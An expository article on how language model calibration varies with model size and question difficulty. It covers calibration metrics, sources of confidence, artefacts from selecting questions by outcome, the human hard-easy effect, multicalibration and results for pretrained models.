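# Language model calibration by model size and question difficulty

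## Calibration, model size and question difficulty: what is measured

A language model learns to predict text and can then answer questions. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Researchers usually summarise calibration as one average error for a whole test, and that error often falls as models grow. But a test mixes easy and hard questions, so a lower average doesn't by itself show that a larger model's confidence is more trustworthy on the hard ones. Those are the questions where wrong answers are common and users most need a trustworthy confidence figure. Results also depend on where the confidence figure comes from and how model size and question difficulty are defined.

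### Calibration error and overconfidence

Measuring calibration takes two numbers per answer: a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that $P(y=1 \mid c=p)=p$ for every confidence level $p$. Nobody can check every level with a finite test, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. A plot of these pairs is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model lies on its diagonal and an overconfident one below it. The expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopts from earlier work by Naeini and colleagues, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

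$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th bin and $N$ the number of answers. Because ECE uses absolute values, it hides whether confidence was too high or too low. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore add a signed measure from psychology:

$$\text{overconfidence}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i$$

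A negative value is underconfidence.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Before the test, a teacher marked five of them as easy and five as hard.

| Questions | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Hard | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

Four of the five answers at 0.9 are right, so that bin has an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1. Three of the five answers at 0.5 are right, so that bin has an accuracy of 0.6 and a gap of 0.1. ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. Mean confidence is 0.7 and seven of the ten answers are right, so overconfidence is zero.

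The pooled ECE hides larger errors that appear when the test is split by difficulty. On the easy questions, mean confidence is 0.74 and accuracy is 1.0, an overconfidence of −0.26. On the hard questions, mean confidence is 0.66 and accuracy is 0.4, an overconfidence of +0.26. ECE within each group is 0.26, more than twice the pooled figure, because pooling put errors of opposite sign into the same bins, where they cancelled. If the bins stay the same, the pooled ECE never exceeds the weighted average of the groups' ECEs. The hard-easy effect is overconfidence on hard questions together with underconfidence (or just less overconfidence) on easy ones, as in this example. To detect it, a study has to measure calibration separately within difficulty strata, which are groups of questions of similar difficulty.

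However, splitting leaves fewer answers in each bin, and small bins produce gaps by chance. With only four answers in a bin at 50% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model shows an average gap of about 0.19, so a high ECE on a small set of hard questions may be mostly noise. ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen. Michael and colleagues use ten equal intervals plus an extra bin for a confidence of exactly 1, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts equal numbers of predictions into ten bins.

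Some benchmarks report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, do so, and *TCSAlgBench* (2026) writes out the formula:

$$\mathrm{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\sum_{k}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_k)-\mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}$$

RMS calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, which gives large gaps more weight. On the same bins, it is never lower than the ECE, so RMS and ECE figures are not directly comparable.

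### Calibrated, but unable to tell right from wrong

A model that puts 70% confidence on every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a model that is always wrong, reports 0% confidence, and so has a calibration error of zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that always reports 95% confidence and is right 93% of the time has an ECE of 0.02. This matters when comparing model sizes, because a larger model can reach a lower ECE just by getting more answers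 right with the same confidence.

The missing property is discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

The constant 70% model has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The ten answers in the table contain 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 8 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them would leave it unchanged but could make the model badly calibrated.

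The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses it because it is a proper scoring rule: a model gets the lowest expected score by reporting the actual probability that it is right. The score has a calibration part and a refinement part, as *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) notes. When all answers in a bin share one confidence value, the split is exact:

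$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2+\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

For the table this gives 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21, and for the constant 70% model it gives 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. The same Brier score can therefore come from slight miscalibration with some discrimination or from perfect calibration with none. The refinement part also depends on accuracy, and is largest when a model is right half the time. Random guessing among four options at 25% confidence scores 0.1875, which is better than either of these models, even though they answer 70% of their questions correctly. A difference in Brier score between an easy stratum and a hard one is therefore partly a difference in accuracy, and is weak evidence about calibration by itself.

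### Where the confidence figure comes from

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each with a probability. Suppose an answer has $T$ tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_T$, each one depending on the question and on the tokens already written. The token probability of the whole answer is the product:

$$P_{\text{answer}}=q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_T$$

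The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so many studies use the geometric mean, $(P_{\text{answer}})^{1/T}$. Multiple choice is simpler. Kadavath and colleagues show the model lettered options and read the probability of each letter. They also use P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when shown a proposed answer. All these probabilities depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and read its token probability after a bare question and again after the prompt that had produced it. Changing the preceding text sometimes changed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated.

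Sampled confidence needs no access to probabilities. The researcher asks the same question $n$ times, groups the answers by meaning and takes the share of the largest group. If seven of ten samples name Canberra as the capital of Australia and three name Sydney, sampled confidence in Canberra is 0.7. The grouping can be crude string matching, but *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) merges differently worded answers that mean the same thing, then computes an entropy over the groups, $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$. This entropy is zero when all samples agree and grows as they disagree more. It can rank answers for AUROC, but it is not a probability of being right, so ECE does not apply to it directly.

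Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Phan and colleagues, for example, ask for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. *ConfidenceBench* scores refusals as random guesses at 25%, because excluding them would favor models that refuse most often on difficult questions.

Calibration results for one source of confidence may not hold for another, because each source measures a different quantity. Token probability measures how likely a particular wording is, sampled confidence measures how often the model's answers share a meaning, and stated confidence is more generated text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) observes that when a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample,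 its sampled confidence is 1, but the words of that answer may still have a low token probability. This can happen when many phrasings share one meaning. Pretrained models are also poor at following a request for a percentage, and companies often withhold the token probabilities of their chat products, so the two kinds of model may be measured with different sources. A gap between their published results may therefore come entirely from the source of confidence rather than from the models.

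### What counts as a larger model

The clearest measure of model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Kadavath and colleagues compare models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens. Holding the data fixed removes one confound, but larger models still use more training compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. A small model trained on more tokens can use as much compute as a larger one.

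A system's size can also be measured by the compute it uses while answering, and a system that is "bigger" in this sense may have fewer parameters. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares a model that searches over or revises its answers with a model about 14 times its size.

The size and training compute of most commercial models are secret. Of the 14 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only IBM and Writer disclose the compute of their final training run. Researchers have tried to infer size from model outputs. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) derives lower bounds from how well a model continues famous texts, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates size from factual accuracy, with wide error bands. Others infer relative size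 from product names. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, treats GPT-4o as larger than GPT-4o-mini.

When none of this is possible, overall accuracy has to serve as a proxy for model size. It is a poor proxy because better data and post-training also raise accuracy. It is especially problematic for studying calibration because ECE and overconfidence are both calculated from accuracy and confidence, so a correlation between "scale" and calibration error may partly result from the calculation itself.

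### What makes a question hard

Traditionally, exam writers assign difficulty levels to questions, or researchers measure how many people answer them correctly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has both an assigned level and measured human accuracy, which *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives as 65% for experts in the field and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Questions that are hard for people are not always hard for models. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of about −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of competition mathematics problems and model accuracy, so the ratings only partly predict how well models do. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) finds that most human measures, including school grade, have little or no positive correlation with difficulty for models.

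Many studies compare a hard dataset with an easy one, but datasets also differ in subject, answer format and the number of faulty reference answers, any of which can shift calibration. A benchmark can avoid some of this by rating the difficulty of its own questions in advance. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) derives difficulty from the biological taxonomy alone, so the difficulty levels are the same for every model and don't depend on any model's errors.

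A natural measure of a factual question's difficulty is how rarely the fact appears in the pretraining text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, count the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is approximate, since only about 60% of the documents were relevant in a manual check. It also requires access to the training text, which few developers grant. Counts from a public database are a weak replacement, as *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.29 between them and counts in one pretraining corpus.

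Another approach defines difficulty by the failures of other models. *RealMath* (2025) calls a problem hard if none of several older, weaker models solved it. Kordi and colleagues use thousands of models and item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P(r_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

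where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the question's difficulty. The two are equal when the chance is 50%. The formula gives each question a single difficulty for all models, so it cannot represent a question that is hard for one family and easy for another. Benchmark builders also filter by failure. Phan and colleagues sent questions to expert review only after leading models had failed them, and Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. Difficulty of this kind ages quickly as models improve.

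A study can also define difficulty by how often the model being tested fails. Snell and colleagues draw 2,048 samples per question and sort the questions into five equal groups by the share of right answers. Equal groups work for a single model but are misleading for comparing models of different sizes, because the hardest fifth for a strong model may contain questions that it usually gets right. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) therefore uses fixed limits, counting questions as hard below a 10% pass rate and easy above 50%. A large and a small model then have different sets of hard questions, so part of any difference between their results comes from the questions. Selecting questions that a model fails can also, by itself, make the model look overconfident.

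LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, avoids failures altogether by using a known probability of success. The model learns a person's sex $s$ and minimum age $a$, guesses the age at death $k$, and states its confidence that the guess is within $r$ years. Official life tables give the true probability:

$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving to age $i$ and $q_i$ the chance of dying at that age. Difficulty is 1 minus the probability for the best possible guess, so narrowing the radius from 20 years to 1 makes the task harder and changes nothing else. The price is a narrow kind of difficulty. The uncertainty lies in the world and no amount of knowledge would remove it, whereas a question about an obscure fact is hard because the model lacks something that it could have learned. Good calibration on LifeEval need not extend to obscure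 facts.

### Pretraining and post-training

A model's size is usually fixed at the start of pretraining, which adjusts its parameters on a vast body of text to raise the probability of each next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. This is another proper scoring rule, so it rewards probabilities that match real frequencies in the text. The resulting pretrained (base) model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training turns it into a chat model, commonly beginning with supervised fine-tuning on example requests and good responses. Preference optimisation then uses comparisons between responses, made by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these comparisons and scores new responses, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the compared pairs without a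 reward model. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where a program checks the final answer. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so confident and hesitant errors receive the same score.

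## How accuracy alone can create a difficulty pattern

If a model attaches the same high confidence to every answer, its calibration error will be larger on hard questions than on easy ones, because the error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, and only accuracy changes. For the same reason, the error will fall from one such model to the next as accuracy rises. The choice of questions can add to these patterns, since selecting questions that models got wrong makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look overconfident. Psychologists studying human confidence met the same problems decades ago and disagreed about how much of the effect they had found was real.

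### Fixed confidence, rising accuracy

If a model has confidence $c$ in every answer, all its answers fall into one bin. With accuracy $a$, the calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=|c-a|$$

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the case of an overconfident model, whose confidence $c$ is higher than its accuracy $a$. Its ECE is $c-a$, so if confidence stays the same, each extra point of accuracy lowers the ECE by one point. Since confidence cannot exceed 1, the ECE cannot exceed $1-a$.

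The same ceiling holds when confidence varies, as long as the model is overconfident in every bin. All the gaps then have the same sign and the absolute values drop out:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)=\bar c-a\le 1-a$$

where $\bar c$ is mean confidence. A model that is overconfident only on average can break the ceiling. Suppose that half its answers have 60% confidence and are all right, while the other half have 100% confidence and are all wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, but its ECE is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.70. Every model does obey a lower limit, which Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, derives from the triangle inequality: ECE is never smaller than $|\bar c-a|$.

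A model that is overconfident throughout can have an ECE of at most 0.05 on questions where it is 95% accurate, but up to 0.70 where it is 30% accurate. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* warns about uniformly high confidence on easy tests for this reason. In multiple choice, accuracy also limits how far confidence can err in each direction. A model that picks the most probable of $K$ options has a confidence of at least $1/K$, so at accuracy $a$ its overconfidence lies between $1/K-a$ and $1-a$. With four options, that range is −5 to +70 points at 30% accuracy and −70 to +5 points at 95% accuracy.

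Yang and colleagues extend the argument to models whose confidence varies. They imagine two models with the same spread of confidence on right answers (mean $\mu_1$) and the same spread on wrong answers (mean $\mu_0$). Only their accuracy differs. If every bin is overconfident, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mu_0-a\,(1-\mu_1+\mu_0)$$

Suppose mean confidence is $\mu_1=0.95$ on right answers and $\mu_0=0.85$ on wrong ones. Raising accuracy from 50% to 70% then cuts the ECE from 0.40 to 0.22. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, doesn't change. It depends only on the two confidence distributions, which we assumed are the same at both accuracies.

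This fall in ECE is a real improvement, because a person who relies on a confidence of 90% is less misled by a model that is right 70% of the time than by one that is right 50%. But it is no evidence that the larger model's confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and it gives no reason to expect better calibration on questions where accuracy has stayed low.

Yang and colleagues offer fixed confidence only as an illustrative limit, but some real models come close to it. Shen tested eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests, and their median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every case. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on a set of school science questions rose from 33.7% in the smallest model to 91.8% in the largest, and ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023. Shen attributes the drop in ECE to accuracy rising towards a fixed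 level of confidence.

### An example with easy and hard questions

In a hypothetical test, half the questions are easy and half are hard. A small model and a large model both report 90% confidence in every answer. The gap in the table is overconfidence in percentage points.

| Questions | Small model: accuracy | Small model: gap | Large model: accuracy | Large model: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | +20 | 95% | −5 |
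| Hard | 30% | +60 | 35% | +55 |
| All | 50% | +40 | 65% | +25 |

The pooled gap falls from 40 points to 25, but the gap on hard questions falls only from 60 to 55. Easy questions account for 12.5 of the 15 points of improvement.

Even the figure of 25 understates the large model's miscalibration. The model is slightly underconfident on easy questions, and because all its answers share one confidence value, that underconfidence cancels part of its overconfidence on hard ones. Averaging the absolute gaps for easy and hard questions gives (5 + 55)/2 = 30 points. The small model is overconfident on both kinds of question, so its figure stays at 40. The improvement is therefore 10 points, not 15.

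The problem would be worse if nine in ten questions were easy. The large model would then be right 89% of the time, and its pooled ECE would be 0.01. It would look almost perfectly calibrated despite being overconfident by 55 points on the remaining tenth of the questions.

Switching to the Brier score doesn't help. With constant confidence, as Yang and colleagues show, the score is a linear function of accuracy:

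$$\mathrm{BS}=c^2+a(1-2c)$$

At 90% confidence, the Brier score is 0.41 for the small model and 0.29 for the large one. The large model's score is 0.20 lower on easy questions (0.05 versus 0.25) but only 0.04 lower on hard questions (0.53 versus 0.57). Both models have an AUROC of 0.5 because their confidence is constant. To be calibrated on both strata, the large model would have to distinguish the hard questions from the easy ones and lower its confidence on the hard ones to 35%.

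### Choosing questions by their outcome

Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts at 80% confidence and 80 come true, which is perfect calibration. Sorting the forecasts by result makes the forecaster look 20 points underconfident on the 80 that came true, where accuracy is 100%, and 80 points overconfident on the other 20, where accuracy is zero. Calling the first group easy and the second group hard would therefore produce a hard-easy effect despite the perfect calibration.

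Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make a worse forecaster look better, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster knew the centre of the distribution from which each outcome came, and another added 2.5 to that value every time. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the first had an error of 1.35 and the second 1.16. Grouping forecasts by predicted value and then averaging the outcomes in each group avoids this problem. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends this method, which is also how a reliability diagram works.

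Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give an example that helps separate real miscalibration from the artefact. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than B's sunny days. She is right, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on a group that can be identified only after the outcome is known.

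Benchmark builders often keep questions that other models got wrong, as with *Humanity's Last Exam* and SimpleQA, and this produces a weaker form of the artefact. Suppose model B answers 100 questions, each with 80% confidence, and gets 80 right. A benchmark builder then keeps only the 20 questions that model A got wrong. If the two models' errors are unrelated, B gets 16 of those 20 right and still looks calibrated. But if B also got 12 of those 20 wrong, its accuracy on them is only 40%, so it looks 40 points overconfident even though it was calibrated on the original set.

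The size of the artefact depends on how much a model's errors overlap with those of the models used to filter the questions, so it can differ between the models being compared. A model similar to the filter models is likely to look more overconfident than an unrelated model with the same accuracy on the unfiltered questions.

Some of the overconfidence on a filtered set may still be real. If the questions that A failed share a visible feature, such as a long calculation or an obscure name, B could have lowered its confidence on questions with that feature. Otherwise, no model could have done better. The filtered set alone does not show which is the case.

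Keeping only the questions a model gets wrong also raises the share with faulty answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly. It gets 95 of those wrong, and the scoring also marks it wrong on nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. About a third of the questions the filter keeps are then faulty, and a model that answers those correctly and confidently is scored as overconfident.

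### The hard-easy effect in people

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described the human hard-easy effect in 1977. In the usual experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more people, and state their confidence from 50% to 100%. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000), a critical review of the effect, reports that people were overconfident on sets of questions where fewer than about 75% of answers were right and underconfident on easier sets.

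Griffin and Tversky proposed in 1992 that the pattern comes from a flaw in reasoning, in which people attend to how strong the evidence seems and neglect how reliable it is. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, showed that random error could produce much of the pattern without any such flaw. In their account, a person's private judgment may be perfectly calibrated, but the confidence they state includes random error. The same judgments can then look underconfident when researchers sort them by true probability and overconfident when sorted by stated confidence.

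Because the confidence scale has ends, this noise produces a hard-easy effect. Suppose every stated number lands 10 points too high or too low at random. When a person is guessing, the true chance is 50%, the lowest figure the scale allows. Half the reports are 60% and half stay at 50%, so they average 55% and the person looks 5 points overconfident. When the person is certain, the reports are 90% or 100%, and the person looks 5 points underconfident. The errors cancel at 75%, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the crossover between overconfidence and underconfidence. Juslin and colleagues estimate from their own data that this mechanism alone produces about 6 points of overconfidence at the low end of the scale and 6 points of underconfidence at the high end.

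They also point out that, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, a measured accuracy that is too low by chance makes overconfidence look too high, and vice versa. In their example, four groups of answers all have a true accuracy and a mean confidence of 75%, but by chance their measured accuracies are 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The "hard" groups, at 70%, look 5 points overconfident and the "easy" ones, at 80%, look 5 points underconfident, although the groups don't really differ.

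Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 sets of questions from their laboratory. Before the correction, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for each 10-point drop in accuracy. After it, overconfidence rose by 2.0 points (95% interval −0.7 to 4.7). They describe the effect as almost eliminated, which fits the central estimate, but the interval also allows a moderate effect.

The dispute also concerned how researchers choose questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that quiz writers favour surprising facts, which mislead people whose knowledge is usually reliable. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 results from selected questions with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the countries of the world. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points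 and 1 point respectively.

Griffin and Tversky had already objected that random questions were easier than selected ones. When Juslin and colleagues matched selected and random questions at 65% accuracy, overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the random ones. Selection therefore accounts for about half of the overconfidence at that accuracy. Juslin and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and similar effects, but Keren had concluded in 1997 that the evidence ruled out a purely statistical explanation.

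Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, takes a more radical position: the presence of the effect reveals nothing about the quality of a person's confidence. Let $a$ be the accuracy on a set of questions, $\bar c$ the mean confidence and $o=\bar c-a$ the overconfidence. Across many sets,

$$\mathrm{cov}(a,o)=\mathrm{cov}(a,\bar c)-\mathrm{var}(a)$$

A negative value is a hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than one-for-one with measured accuracy. A student who enters random confidences will show it. So will a person who is perfectly calibrated on every question, because measured accuracy on a finite set includes luck that no one can predict.

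This argument convincingly explains why the effect appears, but the size of the effect is still informative. Merkle's calculation draws all the question sets from one distribution of difficulty, so luck accounts for much of the variation between them. When true difficulty varies widely between sets and the sets are large, a perfectly calibrated forecaster shows almost no effect. With 100 questions per set and a standard deviation of 20 points in true accuracy, such a forecaster's overconfidence would rise by about half a point when accuracy drops by 10 points. For a model with constant confidence, it would rise by the full 10 points. If the researchers did not choose the questions by outcome, a measured rise between these limits roughly indicates how far confidence follows difficulty.

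Michael and colleagues apply the noise explanation to language models, describing a model's confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Their LifeEval test scores each guess against a known probability, which removes the luck in measured accuracy. In multiple choice, noise can also inflate the token probability of the chosen answer. If a model has no useful knowledge and its probabilities for four options vary at random around 25%, the option it picks will have a probability above 25%, but it will be right only 25% of the time.

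Two of the causes in this debate, luck in measured accuracy and selection by outcome, are faults of the study, and a better study removes them. Noise in the confidence itself is a property of the language model, so it would remain. Psychologists could reasonably decline to call this noise a cognitive bias, but a user who sees 90% confidence on questions the model gets right 35% of the time has the same problem either way.

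### Calibration within groups

A stricter condition than average calibration, called multicalibration, requires confidence to match accuracy within each of several groups as well. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it to protect groups of people from unfair predictions, for example loan applicants whose qualifications an algorithm overlooks. In the notation of *Scaffolding Sets* (2021), which uses a slightly stronger version, a predictor $\hat p$ is $\alpha$-multicalibrated for the groups $S_1,\dots,S_K$ if

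$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y-\hat p(X)\mid \hat p(X)=v,\;X\in S_k]\,\bigr|\le\alpha$$

for every confidence level $v$ and every group $S_k$. Here $X$ is the question, $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is the largest gap allowed. With difficulty strata as the groups, this is the property that a user needs on hard questions.

A model can be calibrated on average without being calibrated at each difficulty level, because opposite errors in different groups can cancel. For example, a model that always reports 80% confidence but answers 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones correctly is perfectly calibrated on an equal mix, despite being 15 points underconfident on the easy questions and 15 points overconfident on the hard ones. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of models that analyze pulse signals,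 lists the failure to detect such errors within subsets as a drawback of all average calibration measures.

Multicalibration also avoids the selection problem, because it requires calibration only on groups that a computation can recognise from the input, before the outcome is known. Such groups include questions about rarely mentioned people and problems that need ten steps of arithmetic, but not questions that the model got wrong. Requiring calibration on every conceivable group would amount to requiring perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for groups that are large enough and simple enough to recognise, a multicalibrated predictor always exists and is only slightly more complex than the rules that define the groups. They also show that an existing predictor can be made multicalibrated without losing accuracy. So a model need not, in principle, be overconfident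 on recognisably hard questions.

It is less certain that pretraining achieves this. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pretraining should remove any miscalibration that a simple adjustment could fix, since the adjustment would also lower the training loss. Calibration on a particular test also requires that no simple adjustment would lower the loss on that test's questions. They consider this plausible if similar questions make up a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. Questions about obscure facts make up only a small part, so the argument is weaker for them.

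### Checks for a study of size and difficulty

A study needs difficulty labels that don't depend on the answers under test. The tested models' own difficulty ratings are a poor substitute. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the very hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success. Michael and colleagues raise a similar concern about using one model to judge difficulty for others. They also question tests that vary difficulty by giving more or less context, because the effect of each added piece of context is unclear.

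If the tested model's own pass rate is the only available difficulty label, researchers can sort the questions by difficulty using half of the repeated answers and measure calibration on the other half. This prevents a question from counting as hard because of a few unlucky answers. It doesn't remove the selection effect, since questions the model always fails still end up in the hard group, including those that look no different from questions it answers correctly.

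A study should test every model on the same questions and report mean confidence, accuracy and the signed gap between them for each model and stratum. ECE is a poor substitute for the signed gap because it has a bias that can look like a difficulty effect. With 100 answers in a bin, a perfectly calibrated model shows an average absolute gap of about 4 points if its accuracy in that bin is 50%, but less than 2 points if its accuracy is 95%. Chance errors therefore raise ECE more on moderately hard questions than on easy ones. The signed gap avoids this bias because positive and negative errors cancel on average.

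Groups of hard questions are often too small for these analyses. Michael and colleagues began with 230 logic problems from a law school admission test and kept the 86 that every model had answered in a usable form. At the average accuracy of 58.6%, the standard error of one model's accuracy on 86 questions is about 5 points. If the questions are spread evenly over ten confidence bins, the standard error in each bin is about 17 points. In the example with the small and large models, the gap on hard questions differed by 5 points. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 1,400 hard questions per model, or fewer if both models answered the same questions and tended to get the same ones right.

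Guarantees for individual users need even more data. Shen used 200 questions per test to look for a confidence threshold above which, with 95% certainty, a model's error rate would stay below a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, Shen found a threshold for only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test. With a limit of 10%, Shen found none, although the best model's error rate on the remaining science questions was only about 8%.

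## Pretrained models compared across sizes

Studies of pretrained models disagree about whether calibration improves with size. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that it does when a model answers multiple-choice questions and its confidence is the probability it assigns to the chosen letter. Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) found no such improvement when a model answers in its own words and its confidence is the share of its sampled answers that have the same meaning. In their tests, even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Both groups found good calibration on hard questions, which would be impossible if the models were always highly confident. But neither group compared model sizes separately on the easy and hard questions within one dataset, so their results don't settle whether larger models are better calibrated on the hard ones.

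### Lettered questions

Kadavath and colleagues report that calibration improved with size in the 2022 analysis of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks from many contributors. That analysis covered a wide range of models. Gopher, an earlier language model, had also shown promising calibration on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The Gopher result led Kadavath and colleagues to try several ways of presenting the answer options.

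Calibration was best when the prompt labeled each option with a letter and asked for only the letter. For example, a question might ask who was the first president of the United States and offer the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The model's confidence in Washington is the probability it gives to (B). If the prompt didn't show the options, the model would split its probability among "Washington", "George Washington" and longer versions of the same answer. By default, BIG-bench lists the options without letters and makes the model write out its choice in full, and calibration was worse in that format.

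Across all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, ECE fell as model size rose from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Adding five solved examples to the prompt lowered it further. The larger models' confidence also came close to matching their accuracy on four other tests: MMLU, QuALITY (questions about long passages), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and LogiQA (logic problems). LogiQA matters most here because language models often get its questions wrong, so a calibrated model has to give even its preferred option a low probability.

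The published curves make the models look somewhat better calibrated than the ECE does, because they include the probability of every option, right or wrong, while the ECE counts only the option the model gives the highest probability. Kadavath and colleagues note that counting every option would have made the ECE smaller.

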